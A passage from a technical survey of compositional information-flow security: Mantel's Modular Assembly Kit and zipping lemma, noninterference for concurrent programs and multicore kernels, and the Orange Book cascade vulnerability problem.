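| R | *hr*₁*c*₁*hr*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | remove every *h* | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ |
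| BSD | *c*₁*hr*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | delete *h* | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ |
| BSI | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | insert *h* after *c*₁ | *c*₁*hr*₁*c*₂*n*₁ |
| BSIA | *hc*₁ | insert *r*₁ after *h* | *hr*₁*c*₁ |
| FCD | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | delete *h* just before *c*₁ | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ |
| FCI | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | insert *h* just before *c*₁ | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ |

In the BSIA row, *r*₁ is admissible after *h* because *hr*₁ is a trace. *r*₁ is not admissible at the start because A answers only messages it has received.

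The other eight of MAKS's fourteen predicates vary the same changes by allowing corrections anywhere, allowing none, or combining FCI with admissibility.

### Assembling the known properties

Mantel proved that the following selections are equivalent to the properties as their inventors defined them:

| Property | View | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Noninference | all-high | R |
| Separability | all-high | BSD, and BSIA with ρ = *C* |
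| Perfect security property | all-high | BSD, and BSIA with ρ = *E* |
| Generalized noninference | high-input | R |
| Strict GNI | high-input | BSD and BSI |
| Forward correctability | high-input | BSD, BSI, FCD and FCI, with ∇ = Υ = *I* and Δ empty |

Separability and the perfect security property differ only in which past events determine whether a high event is admissible. Separability uses ρ = *C*, so only earlier confidential events count. In the journal of low events described earlier, the high output *e* is therefore admissible even before the first low event. The perfect security property uses ρ = *E*, so all earlier events count, and *e* is not admissible at that point. A larger ρ makes fewer events admissible and therefore gives a weaker property.

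Other known implications follow just as easily. For example, BSD implies R because deleting confidential events one at a time, starting with the last, eventually removes them all. Separability therefore implies noninference.

*The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit* (Mantel, 2005) uses the kit to measure how much McLean's framework can express. Mantel adapted that framework to event systems and proved that it can express a property exactly when the property consists, for a single view, of either R alone or R together with a variant of BSIA that fixes ρ = *C* and allows corrections anywhere in the trace. The perfect security property, for example, doesn't fit because it needs ρ = *E*. The kit also allows a property to use several views. Double GNI, which no single type in McLean's framework expresses, needs one view for the low observer and one for the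 high observer.

### The generalized zipping lemma

Mantel's generalized zipping lemma (2002) extends Johnson and Thayer's zipper proof from forward correctability to the other properties.

Let systems 1 and 2 have event sets *E*₁ and *E*₂ and views (*V*₁, *N*₁, *C*₁) and (*V*₂, *N*₂, *C*₂), and let (*V*, *N*, *C*) be the view of the composite. The views have to fit together as follows:

- *V* ∩ *E*₁ = *V*₁ and *V* ∩ *E*₂ = *V*₂
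- *C* ∩ *E*₁ ⊆ *C*₁ and *C* ∩ *E*₂ ⊆ *C*₂
- *N*₁ ∩ *N*₂ = ∅

The second line does not require equality because a message between the systems can belong to different sets in each system and in the composite. Under the high-input view, a high message from system 1 to system 2 belongs to *N*₁ because it is an output of system 1, and to *C*₂ because it is a high input to system 2. In the composite, it is internal and belongs to *N*.

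Suppose the systems have already performed a sequence τ together. On its own, system 1 could continue with *t*₁ and system 2 with *t*₂. Neither continuation contains events that are confidential for its system, and both match a single sequence λ of events visible to the observer. If one of four conditions holds, the lemma guarantees that the composite can continue τ with some sequence *t* that contains no confidential events and whose visible events are exactly λ.

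The difficulty is that *t*₁ and *t*₂ may disagree about the high messages between the systems. The four conditions differ in whose corrections can disturb whom:

1. **Neither system disturbs the other.** *N*₁ ∩ *E*₂ and *N*₂ ∩ *E*₁ are both empty. The only shared events left in *t*₁ and *t*₂ are visible, and λ already fixes their order, so the two continuations fit together as they are.
2. **Only system 2 disturbs system 1.** *N*₁ ∩ *E*₂ is empty, and system 1 satisfies BSI. The proof inserts system 2's high messages into *t*₁ from left to right. System 1 makes its corrections in events that system 2 does not share, so nothing comes back.
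3. **Only system 1 disturbs system 2.** This is the mirror image: *N*₂ ∩ *E*₁ is empty, and system 2 satisfies BSI.
4. **Each system disturbs the other.** Both systems satisfy BSI, and both satisfy FCI for suitable sets. Every visible event they share must be in ∇₁ or ∇₂. Υ₁ must contain all of *C*₁ ∩ *N*₂, the high messages through which system 2 can disturb system 1, and Υ₂ must contain all of *C*₂ ∩ *N*₁. Finally, *N*₁ ∩ Δ₁ ∩ *E*₂ and *N*₂ ∩ Δ₂ ∩ *E*₁ must be empty, so that no correction made just before a visible event reaches the other system.

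When corrections pass in both directions between the systems, the proof handles visible events one at a time, as Johnson and Thayer's does. If the next shared event *v* is in ∇₁, the proof uses FCI to insert system 2's new messages into system 1's trace immediately before *v*. Unlike forward correctability, the lemma lets system 1 make corrections at that point, as long as they stay inside system 1.

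The lemma joins only traces that no longer contain confidential inputs. A high message sent between components still counts as a confidential input to its receiver, so the composition theorems first use R or BSD to remove such messages. Composition therefore preserves BSI, for example, only if the components also satisfy BSD.

### Three classes of composition result

Conditions 2 and 3 are symmetric, so Mantel sorts the known composition results into three classes, according to whether corrections cross between the systems in no direction, in one direction or in both. GNI belongs to a different class under each kind of connection:

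| Connection | Corrections that cross | What the lemma requires | Does GNI provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | none | nothing more | yes |
| Cascade | from the first system to the second | BSI for the second system | yes |
| Feedback | in both directions | BSI for both, and FCI for one system at each shared low event | BSI only |

In a product, the systems share no events, so a correction in one cannot affect the other. The product therefore preserves all six predicates, with a few side conditions, and every property in the table above. Noninference, separability and the perfect security property are preserved under *every* connection for the same reason, since the all-high view leaves *N* empty and there is nothing to correct. Mantel's scheme groups these cases by that shared reason, while McLean's separates them by type of connection.

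The lemma also explains why the order of a cascade matters. When a system with generalized noninference feeds one with GNI, the composite needs only R to satisfy generalized noninference, and the second system's BSI lets it accept changed messages without changing its low output. In the reverse order, the receiving system has only R, which does not ensure this. The pair that sends "busy" and "idle" leaked for this reason.

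For feedback, the lemma requires less than the theorem that forward correctability is composable. McCullough's A and B share one low event, *c*₂, and neither satisfies FCI there, since both check for pending messages as "cancel" passes between them. The earlier repair made B check later. The lemma implies that changing A instead of B would also work. Suppose the new A may check at any time after it sends "cancel". The composite then has the run *hc*₁*c*₂*n*₂*r*₁*n*₁, in which *n*₂ is B's report. A still holds the high message as "cancel" passes, so B reports an empty queue. A then answers the message and reports an empty queue too. B is still not forward correctable, but the composite satisfies GNI.

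Forward correctability restricts only what happens before low *inputs*. This is enough because every low message between two systems is an input to exactly one of them, so if every system handles its own low inputs, all the shared low events are covered.

### Weakened forward correctability

Forward correctability provides more than the lemma needs. It includes FCD, which the lemma never uses, and it keeps Δ empty, although the lemma forbids only those corrections that reach the other system. **Weakened forward correctability** drops FCD and allows internal events as corrections. Under the high-input view, it consists of

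BSD, BSI, and FCI with ∇ = Υ = *I* and Δ = *E* \ (*I* ∪ *O*).

Mantel proved that weakened forward correctability is composable under general hook-up. Internal events can do no harm because no other system shares them. For example, suppose the original B could discard a pending message through an internal event *d*. It would still fail forward correctability, because *n*₂ cannot follow *r*₁*c*₂ directly. But it could perform *r*₁*dc*₂*n*₂, which weakened forward correctability accepts. When this B is connected to A, the discarded message never returns to A, and both systems can report an empty queue.

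To show that dropping FCD also makes a difference, Mantel gives a system with a high input *h*, a high output *o*, a low input *l* and the traces

*T* = { *h**ⁿ*, *oh**ⁿ*, *hh**ᵐ**lh**ⁿ*, *oh**ᵐ**lh**ⁿ* : *m*, *n* ≥ 0 }.

This is the system mentioned earlier that accepts *l* only after some high event. It passes all three parts of the weakened property:

- *BSD.* The only difficult case is deleting *h* from *hl*. Inserting *o* in its place gives *ol*, which is a trace.
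- *BSI.* Inserting another *h* never prevents *l*. If *o* would come after the new *h*, the correction removes *o*.
- *FCI.* Inserting *h* immediately before *l* always gives a trace, with nothing needed in between.

It fails FCD, which forbids inserting *o* before *l*.

In 1996, Zakinthinos and Lee described forward correctability as the weakest composable property that does no more than rule out conditions on low inputs. Mantel's result contradicts this, although Mantel also finds their theorem ambiguous because it relies on several terms they never define formally. Zakinthinos and Lee assume input totality, which Mantel's system lacks because it refuses *l* at the start, but a small change to the system satisfies this assumption and preserves the contradiction. The modified system accepts *h* and *l* at any time, can produce *o* at any time, and can print a low output *p* only if some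 earlier *l* had a high event before it. In any trace, *o* can replace a deleted *h*, and an extra *h* never prevents *p*, so BSD, BSI and FCI all hold. FCD still fails, because *hlp* is a trace but no run has *l* and then *p* without a high event before *l*.

Mantel concludes that the new property makes forward correctability obsolete, just as forward correctability had made restrictiveness obsolete, because a weaker property should be easier to verify. This is fair if only traces matter, but restrictiveness also constrains a system's internal choices, which none of these predicates can capture.

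### Properties that nobody checked

Some systems satisfy these predicates trivially. If a system has no confidential events, all six hold, because there is nothing to delete or insert. If a system has no visible events, R, BSD, FCD and FCI hold, because any trace looks the same to the observer. BSI also holds if such a system accepts every confidential event at any time.

As with restrictiveness, an integrator can therefore attach an unverified program to the high side of a secure system, provided the program takes no direct part in visible events. Such a program automatically satisfies noninference, separability and the perfect security property, and it also satisfies GNI and forward correctability if it is input total. Only systems that handle both confidential and visible events need a proof, so Mantel recommends designs with few such systems.

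Composition can also create a nontrivial property of the whole, which Mantel calls an *emergent* property. Mantel proved that a composite of any number of components satisfies BSD, BSI and certain forms of FCI if each component satisfies BSD and BSI, no event belongs to more than two components, and corrections can pass between any two components in at most one direction. There is no need to verify FCI for the components or the whole.

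The result covers some networks with feedback, such as a ring of three components, X, Y and Z, in which high messages go from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X. Each pair passes the test, although corrections can travel all the way round the ring. If a high message reaches X just before a low event that X shares with Z, X may have to correct its messages to Y, and Y may have to respond. But Y takes no part in the low event, so it can wait until the event is over. In a ring of two, both components take part in every low message between them, so neither can wait, which is why only feedback between two components can break GNI.

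McCullough's example satisfies GNI if a third component is added that only passes each of B's answers on to A. This relay has no visible events, so the only thing to prove about it is that it accepts every message. A high message can then be in the relay while "cancel" passes from A to B, and both A and B can report an empty queue.

However, its security has hardly improved. As in McLean's calculation, suppose a system with nothing pending prints its report half the time, and a message sent by the Trojan horse is equally likely to be in A, B or the relay. The low user then sees both reports in 25% of runs when the Trojan horse blocks high input and in about 8% when it sends a message. Under the emergent property, the low user cannot be certain of the secret but still gets strong statistical evidence about it.

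### The machine-checked version

In *I-MAKS*, Grewe, Mantel and colleagues (2018) translated the whole kit into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. Bračevac, Gay and colleagues (2018) released the formal proofs in *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties*. The work uncovered one mistake, an incorrect step in the proof of the generalized zipping lemma. The lemma was correct, and Grewe and colleagues repaired its proof.

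The Isabelle version also relaxes the assumption of input totality. The 2002 lemma requires BSI, but Bračevac and colleagues require only BSIA and a guarantee that each system accepts any high message through which the other's corrections can disturb it. Zakinthinos and Lee had suggested this kind of interface requirement.

To verify a single component, an evaluator can use one of the fourteen *unwinding theorems*, which replace reasoning about whole traces with conditions on single steps. For BSD, the evaluator looks for a relation between states, read here as "σ can imitate σ′", that satisfies two conditions:

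- If a confidential event takes the system from σ to σ′, then σ can imitate σ′.
- If σ can imitate σ′ and σ′ can perform an event that is not confidential, then σ can perform some sequence with the same visible events and no confidential ones. Afterwards, the state reached from σ can imitate the state reached from σ′.

Unlike the equivalence relation in restrictiveness, this relation may hold in only one direction. For BSI, the evaluator replaces the first condition with its reverse. Every confidential event must be possible in every reachable state, and at least one resulting state must be able to imitate the state before the event.

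The composition theorems cover eleven of the fourteen predicates. The other three delete or insert single events and allow corrections anywhere in the trace. One of them is the insertion predicate that Mantel uses to express the weaker, interleaving version of GNI.

Other researchers have extended MAKS to encrypted communication, systems that never terminate, and automatic model checking. Early case studies applied it to multi-threaded programs, location data in mobile phone networks, and software agents that compare prices. By 2018, Grewe and colleagues had not yet used the Isabelle version in a case study comparable to the verified social media platforms.

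### What trace sets leave out

Mantel's kit describes a system only by its set of traces, so it cannot distinguish two systems with the same traces. For example, the processes *l*₁.*h*.*l*₂ + *l*₁.*l*₂ and *l*₁.(*h*.*l*₂ + *l*₂) both have exactly the traces *l*₁, *l*₁*h*, *l*₁*l*₂, *l*₁*hl*₂ and the empty trace. The first process fails nondeducibility on composition and the second passes, but no choice of view and predicates can reject the first and accept the second.

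The kit also excludes some requirements that do depend only on traces. Grewe and colleagues require every predicate to be a *closure property*, meaning that any set of traces can be made to satisfy it by adding traces. The requirement that either every run shows the low user 0 or every run shows the low user 1 is not a closure property. If a system already has runs of both kinds, adding more cannot make it satisfy the requirement.

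Mantel's predicates also don't account for probabilities. McLean's system that prints either the secret or a random string satisfies BSD and BSI under the high-input view, no matter how rarely it prints the random string. An evaluator who needs a limit on how much such a system reveals has to measure the leak, which none of the predicates do.

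## Programs that share memory

The systems described so far exchange messages, so outside information reaches them only through input events. The threads of a single program usually communicate through shared variables instead. A thread is a sequence of commands that runs alongside others in the same memory, and a scheduler chooses which thread takes the next step. Between any two steps of one thread, another thread may change a variable that the first is about to read. Every read therefore acts as an input and every write as an output. High variables hold secrets, and low variables are public. A secure program must not let the initial values of high variables affect the final values of low ones.

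### A cleared variable and a race

In *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow give a very small example of two threads that are each secure alone but leak information when run together. In the example, the variables *h* and *h′* are high and *l* is low.

- First thread: *h* := 0; *l* := *h*
- Second thread: *h* := *h′*

The first thread clears *h* and then publishes it, so on its own it always leaves 0 in *l*. The second only copies one high variable into another. Together they have three possible orders:

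| Order of steps | Final value of *l* |
|---|---|
| *h* := *h′*, *h* := 0, *l* := *h* | 0 |
| *h* := 0, *h* := *h′*, *l* := *h* | the secret in *h′* |
| *h* := 0, *l* := *h*, *h* := *h′* | 0 |

A second example, from Volpano and Smith's *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, leaks information through timing. The high variable *x* is 0 or 1, *y* is low, and *skip* is a step that does nothing.

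- First thread: (if *x* = 1 then *skip*; *skip*); *y* := 1
- Second thread: *skip*; *y* := 0

When run alone, the first thread always leaves 1 in *y* and the second always leaves 0. When they run together, the final value depends on which thread writes last. Either thread can write last whatever the value of *x*, so the combined program satisfies a possibilistic property. But the first thread takes two extra steps when *x* = 1, which makes it more likely to write last. If the scheduler alternates strictly, starting with the first thread, the final value of *y* is exactly *x*.

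Suppose instead that the scheduler flips a fair coin at every step. When *x* = 0, each thread needs two steps, and *y* ends as 1 with probability 1/2. When *x* = 1, the first thread needs four steps and the second needs two. The first thread finishes first only if the scheduler picks it on at least four of the first five flips, which has probability 6/32, so the probability that *y* ends as 1 rises to 13/16. If we replace every *skip* with ten *skip*s, *y* ends as 1 about 97.5% of the time when *x* = 1 and 0.3% of the time when *x* = 0.

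Volpano and Smith's remedy is a command called *protect*, which makes a branch run as one uninterrupted step. If the programmer protects the branch on *x*, the first thread always takes two steps, and the probability is 1/2 in both cases. Their type system also forbids assigning a high value to a low variable, which excludes the first example. In addition, it forbids writing to low variables inside a branch on a secret and using a secret to control a *while* loop. They proved that under these rules the distribution of final low values does not depend on the secrets. However, *protect* hides a branch's duration only from other threads, and an outside observer with a clock may still measure it. Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), in *Security for Multithreaded Programs under Cooperative Scheduling*, consider the command useful but nonstandard.

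### Strong security

Language definitions usually leave the choice of scheduler open, so Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, looked for a condition that works with any scheduler. The result was **strong security**, which Mantel and Sabelfeld (2002), in *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*, define by a bisimulation. For threads that do not start new threads, it relates two commands *C* and *D* under the following condition. Take any memories *m*₁ and *m*₂ that agree on the low variables. If *C* can take a step from *m*₁, giving *C′* and *m*₁′, then *D* must be able to take a step from *m*₂, giving some *D′* and *m*₂′, such that

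- *m*₁′ and *m*₂′ agree on the low variables, and
- *C′* and *D′* are again related.

A command is strongly secure if it is related to itself. Every step in the definition starts from two new memories instead of continuing from *m*₁′ and *m*₂′, so the definition covers anything that other threads may do in between, provided they keep the low variables equal.

The first thread in each example is not strongly secure. After *h* := 0, the remaining command *l* := *h* must be secure even if *h* is 0 in one memory and 1 in the other, and it is not. In the race, after the test of *x*, one copy of the thread is about to write *y* while the other still has two *skip*s to run. Adding an *else* branch with two *skip*s would make the racing thread strongly secure.

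Strong security composes because it covers every pair of memories that agree on the low variables. Suppose a set of strongly secure threads runs from two such memories, and the scheduler picks the same thread in both runs. That thread's steps match, so the new memories also agree on the low variables. The other threads have not changed, and their security still holds from the new memories. Both runs also have the same number of threads left at each point, so a scheduler without access to secrets has no basis for treating the runs differently.

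Mantel and Sabelfeld relate this condition to the predicates of Mantel's kit. They translate a program into an event system whose environment can set any variable at any time. Setting a high variable is a confidential event, and the scheduler's actions are visible. The program is strongly secure exactly when this system satisfies BSD and BSI, the two halves of strict GNI. They then add message passing between programs with separate memories, and prove that a distributed system is secure if every thread in it is secure.

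The condition is very strict. Popescu and colleagues give the command

if *h* = 0 then (*h* := 1; *h* := 2) else *h* := 3

which never touches a low variable. It still fails strong security, because one branch takes longer than the other.

### Criteria that ignore timing

One way to accept such commands is to assume a weaker observer. Popescu and colleagues compare several definitions of this kind, all with machine-checked proofs. A command is *discreet* if it never changes a low variable. Under *01-bisimilarity*, one run can take a step that changes no low variable without the other run taking a matching step. Under *weak bisimilarity*, the other run can match a single step with any number of steps. A termination-sensitive version of weak bisimilarity also requires that if one run can finish, the other can too.

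| Criterion | Running threads in parallel | Running one command after another | Branches on a secret that it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreetness | preserved | preserved | discreet ones |
| Strong security | preserved | preserved | those that match step for step |
| 01-bisimilarity | preserved | not always | discreet ones |
| Weak bisimilarity | preserved | not always | discreet ones |
| Termination-sensitive weak bisimilarity | preserved | preserved | discreet ones that can always finish |

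Parallel composition preserves all five because each definition, like strong security, allows for changes to memory between steps. Security is harder to preserve when programs run in sequence. For example, the loop "while *h* = 0 do *h* := 0" is discreet, and *l* := 4 is harmless. But if the loop runs first, *l* becomes 4 only when *h* is not 0, so the value of *l* depends on *h*.

Popescu and colleagues also propose a new criterion that assumes the whole program terminates. If two programs meet it, so does their combination, whether they run in sequence or in parallel. The syntactic check derived from it accepts more programs than the earlier checks they compare it with. One such program counts *h* down to 0, adding 1 to *h′* each time, and then sets *l* to 4. If *h* starts at 0 or above, the program finishes when it runs alone, but another thread that kept raising *h* could keep it in the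 loop forever. The criterion's guarantee applies to this program only if no other thread prevents it from finishing.

Even the termination-sensitive version of weak bisimilarity does not rule out the race. Both threads satisfy it, so the pair does too, but a scheduler that chooses between them by coin flip still reveals *x*. 01-bisimilarity rejects the first thread, because one run may be about to write *y* while the other still has two steps of *skip* left. Popescu and colleagues do not cover probabilities or independence from the scheduler. An evaluator who accepts a thread under weak bisimilarity therefore needs another reason to believe races will not expose its timing.

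### When the scheduler must be fair

Progress-insensitive noninterference, the condition that Jif and JSFlow enforce, is weaker in a related way. One of two runs may stop producing public output, as long as they never disagree about what comes next. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld use two programs to show how it fails under fair parallel composition:

- *A* reads a secret number and prints 0 if the number is even.
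- *B* prints 1.

The observer can see that *A* has received a number but not which number. When run alone, *A* prints either 0 or nothing, which the condition allows, and *B* always prints 1. The two programs are then run side by side under a fair scheduler, which keeps giving both of them turns.

| Secret number | Possible public outputs |
|---|---|
| Even | 0 then 1, or 1 then 0 |
| Odd | 1 |

Noninterference requires a run with an odd number that matches the output "0 then 1", but every run with an odd number outputs 1 first. An unfair scheduler could avoid this mismatch by never letting *B* print, because printing nothing is compatible with any output. Parallel composition therefore preserves progress-insensitive noninterference only if the scheduler may starve a program.

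Program *A* alone already reveals something, because anyone who sees a 0 knows that the number is even. But while *A* is silent, the observer cannot tell whether a 0 is still coming. *B* can serve as a clock. If the observer knows that the scheduler lets *A* finish first, a 1 with no 0 before it shows that the number is odd.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that the same failure occurs in a fair product, where the programs exchange no messages, and that a fair cascade can also fail. Replacing one component with a stricter one does not help, since *B* already satisfies progress-sensitive noninterference. To be sure that the combined system is secure when fairness matters, a designer can keep each progress-insensitive program at security levels that no other program uses, so that its missing outputs cannot affect what observers learn from the others. Alternatively, the designer can require every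 program to satisfy progress-sensitive noninterference.

The progress-sensitive condition also catches leaks that forward correctability misses. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld describe a program that keeps checking for high messages and prints a low 0 when it finds none. If high messages never stop arriving, the program may never print the 0, but if none arrive, it must eventually print it. Forward correctability misses this difference because it covers only finite traces, and the program could still print the 0 after any finite trace that lacks one.

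### Assumptions and guarantees about variables

The other way to relax strong security is to limit what the surrounding threads may do. Mantel, Sands and Sudbrock (2011), in *Assumptions and Guarantees for Compositional Noninterference*, start from two harmless threads that strong security rejects:

- *debug* := False; if *debug* then *log* := *log* + *secret*
- *temp* := *key*1; *key*1 := *key*2; *key*2 := *temp*; *temp* := 0

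The first thread writes the secret to the public log only if another thread sets *debug* to True at the wrong moment. The second swaps two secret keys through a public variable, *temp*, and then clears it, so it leaks only if another thread reads *temp* during the swap. A security definition that allows for every thread that might run alongside must reject either these two threads or the ones that would expose their secrets, even though few programmers would intend such interference.

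Mantel and colleagues therefore let the programmer annotate a thread with two kinds of **assumption**, that no other thread currently reads a variable or that none currently writes it. There are two matching kinds of **guarantee** about the thread's own behaviour. The security condition is still a step-by-step bisimulation, but with two changes:

- Between steps, other threads cannot change a variable covered by a no-write assumption.
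- The two memories need not agree on a low variable covered by a no-read assumption.

Under the composition theorem, the whole program is secure if three conditions hold. Each thread must be secure under its own assumptions, each must keep its guarantees, and whenever one thread makes an assumption, every other thread must be giving the matching guarantee.

### Verifying a small program

We can use this method to repair the first example by adding a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time:

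- First thread: take the lock; *h* := 0; *l* := *h*; release the lock
- Second thread: take the lock; *h* := *h′*; release the lock

While the first thread holds the lock, it assumes that no other thread writes *h*. The second thread guarantees that it will write *h* only while it holds the lock. Threads start with no guarantees, so the second must declare this guarantee before the first takes the lock. The type system of Mantel and colleagues records whether the current *value* of a variable covered by an assumption is secret, even if the variable itself is high.

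| First thread's step | Value in *h* afterwards | Why the type system accepts the step |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lock and assume no writes to *h* | secret | *h* may still hold an old secret |
| *h* := 0 | public | 0 is a constant, and no other thread can overwrite it yet |
| *l* := *h* | public | a public value may go into a low variable |
| Drop the assumption and release the lock | treated as secret | *h* is a high variable, so it may hold any value |

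The second thread needs no assumptions, since it only copies one high variable into another. The first thread's assumption always has a matching guarantee, because the second thread suspends its guarantee only while it holds the lock, and the first cannot hold the lock at the same time. All three conditions hold, so *l* cannot reveal *h′*. Without the lock, the second thread might write *h* while the first assumes that nobody does, and the program would fail the check for a matching guarantee.

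The key swap works similarly, with a no-read assumption on *temp*. The variable holds a secret once it receives *key*1, and it must hold a public value again before the thread drops the assumption. If the programmer forgot to overwrite *temp*, the type system would reject the thread at that point.

Mantel and colleagues also verify a server thread that may send secret data only to local requesters. The thread checks who is asking and what they want, prepares an answer and sends it. If another thread could change an outsider's request for public data into one for secret data after the check, the server would send the secret to the outsider. No-write assumptions on the request, its source and the result of the check rule this out. A no-read assumption on the answer lets the thread keep the answer in a low variable until the thread has sent and deleted it.

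The method has two limits. First, it still requires steps to match one for one, so it rejects the racing thread, as strong security does. Second, each thread can be proved secure separately, but the threads must be checked together to confirm that their assumptions and guarantees match. For this check, Mantel and colleagues suggest an existing kind of automated analysis that finds which points in a program can be active at the same time, but it needs the whole program. An integrator who buys certified threads would still have to run the check after combining them, though it covers only access to variables, not secrecy.

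*A Formalization of Assumptions and Guarantees for Compositional Noninterference* (Grewe, Mantel and Schoepe, 2014) provides a machine-checked version of the theory. *Taming Message-passing Communication in Compositional Reasoning about Confidentiality* (Li, Mantel and Tasch, 2017) applies similar reasoning to distributed programs that communicate by messages.

### Logics that track ownership

Separation logics can also make the matching of assumptions compositional. In these logics, a thread may use a part of memory only if it holds permission for it. Full permission means that no other thread can read or write that part, and shared permission means that all threads may read it but none may write to it. Mantel and colleagues note that these permissions correspond to combinations of their assumptions and guarantees. However, threads pass permissions to each other only through operations such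 as taking and releasing a lock, so a proof about one thread has to mention the lock but not the other threads. The logic needs special rules for each kind of synchronisation, but the annotations of Mantel and colleagues work with any kind.

To prove secrecy, the logic must also be *relational*, meaning that its statements compare two runs. In the example with the lock, taking the lock gives the first thread permission to access *h* but no information about its value. After *h* := 0, the proof can establish that *h* has the same value in both runs, so the thread may copy *h* to *l*. When the thread releases the lock, it gives up the permission, and the proof can no longer use what it established about *h*. The proof stays valid when any number of other threads run alongside, as long as they follow the same rules for the lock.

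*Formalization of security* (2026) surveys several systems of this kind. Ernst and Murray's logic, SecCSL, handles C-like programs in which the secrecy of one piece of data can depend on another, as when a flag marks a message as secret. The automated prover SecC implements it, and a proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the logic is sound. Frumin, Krebbers and Birkedal built SeLoC in the Iris framework for concurrent programs that can pass functions as data. SeLoC proves a timing-sensitive form of noninterference, so it addresses leaks like the one in the race. COVERN, by Murray, Sison and Engelhardt, also handles data whose secrecy can change, and it ties access to shared variables to locks.

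### Kernels that run on several processors

Operating-system kernels are an important application of these methods, because a kernel keeps programs apart while sharing memory among its own parts. *Event-based Compositional Reasoning of Information-Flow Security for Concurrent Systems* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2016) explains why earlier proofs do not apply to multicore machines. The proof for seL4, a small verified kernel, treats each system call as a single step because it assumes that nothing interrupts the kernel's code. On a multicore machine, several system calls can run at once, and checking every way their steps could interleave would make the proof enormous.

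Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a system as a set of *events*. Unlike the atomic events of earlier sections, each of these may take many steps, and one event might be a whole system call. Each event's specification has a *rely* condition, which limits how the rest of the system may change the shared state, and a *guarantee* condition, which limits how the event itself may change it. The security check uses the guarantee, so events can be checked one at a time. If every event passes and nothing outside the system can interfere with its state, the whole system is secure. Zhao and colleagues used this method to verify a specification of a multicore kernel based on ARINC 653, an industrial standard for keeping programs on the same machine separate.

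A secure specification does not guarantee a secure implementation. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a function for sending messages. In the example, thread *t*₂ may not send anything to *t*₁. When it tries, the function first adds 1 to a counter of messages sent to *t*₁, then checks the policy, refuses the request and subtracts 1. The call as a whole changes nothing, so a method that treats it as one step detects no leak. But *t*₁ can read the counter from another processor before the subtraction and learn that *t*₂ tried to send. This is the same kind of leak as reading *temp* in the middle of the swap.

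The function also leaks information by telling a sender when the receiver's queue is full. If *t*₁ may send to *t*₂ but not the reverse, *t*₂ can still signal to *t*₁ by choosing whether to empty its queue. The secure version checks the policy before changing anything else and discards messages that do not fit without telling the sender.

To catch such leaks, Sun and colleagues compare the implementation with the specification one step at a time. If a step of the implementation changes what some thread can observe, the specification must contain a corresponding step that does the same, and the policy must treat both alike. They prove this separately for each component, again using rely and guarantee conditions. They showed that two covert channels known from the single-core version of ARINC 653 also exist in the multicore version, and proved a revised design secure. They also verified a sealed-bid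 auction, which has to release some information deliberately. In their model, threads cannot observe timing and scheduling is assumed not to depend on secrets, so it does not cover races like Volpano and Smith's.

All of these proofs also depend on how the memory behaves. On many modern processors, threads may see writes out of program order. Suppose one thread clears *h* and then sets a flag to mark *h* as safe to print. Without an instruction that enforces the order, another thread might see the flag first and print the old secret. *Information flow security on persistent memory* (2026) builds on work about such reordering and considers memory that keeps its contents when the power fails. In such memory, a crash during the key swap could leave a secret in *temp*, with no thread left to clear it.

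## Networks of systems certified to different levels

The composition theorems discussed so far assume that each component certainly has some property. Buyers of real systems usually get weaker evidence, such as a grade based on how hard evaluators think the system is to break. These grades do not carry over to a network either. An attacker who breaks two moderately strong systems in turn can move a secret across a wider range of security levels than either system was trusted to keep separate.

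### Ratings and ranges

The best-studied grades come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which stayed in use until 2000. From weakest to strongest, they are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Systems in the B classes must label data by sensitivity, and each higher B class requires a more robust design. A1 also requires formal verification. Each class is an **assurance level**, which represents the minimum effort an attacker needs to break the system.

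The wider the range of data and users on a system, the higher its level must be. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) set a minimum class for each value of a *risk index*. Abrams, Child and colleagues (1990), in *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*, calculate the index by rating the most sensitive data and the least trusted user, then subtracting the second rating from the first:

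| Most sensitive data | Lowest user clearance | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Confidential | 3 − 2 = 1 | B1 |
| Top secret | Secret | 5 − 3 = 2 | B2 |
| Top secret | Confidential | 5 − 2 = 3 | B3 |

Top-secret data scores 5 instead of 4 because its loss would do exceptionally grave damage. If some users have no clearance, the index for top-secret data is 5, which according to the guideline was beyond the technology of the time.

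Each system also has an **accreditation range**, the set of levels that its owners trust it to keep apart and label correctly when it sends data out. A C2 system may hold both confidential and secret files, but its owners don't trust it to keep them apart. It must therefore label everything it sends as secret, so its range contains only the secret level.

When two systems are linked, each checks that the other may receive data at the level it is about to send. The *Trusted Network Interpretation*, which extended the Orange Book to networks in 1987, warns that these local checks are not enough. Suppose one system holds top-secret and secret data, another holds secret and confidential data, and they exchange secret data. An attacker can break the first system to relabel a top-secret file as secret, send the file over the link, and break the second to relabel it as confidential. The file passes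 every check on the link because it is marked secret when it crosses.

This is the **cascade vulnerability problem**. ("Cascade" here is unrelated to the one-way connections called cascades in earlier sections.) The problem would not arise if both systems were unbreakable, because neither would ever relabel data to a lower level.

### A four-system example

Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan (2005), in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem*, work through a network of four systems:

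| System | Levels it holds | Rating | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | top secret, secret | B2 | to F at top secret, to H at secret |
| F | top secret, secret, confidential | B3 | to E at top secret, to G at secret |
| G | secret, confidential | B2 or lower | to F and H at secret |
| H | secret | C2 | to E and G at secret |

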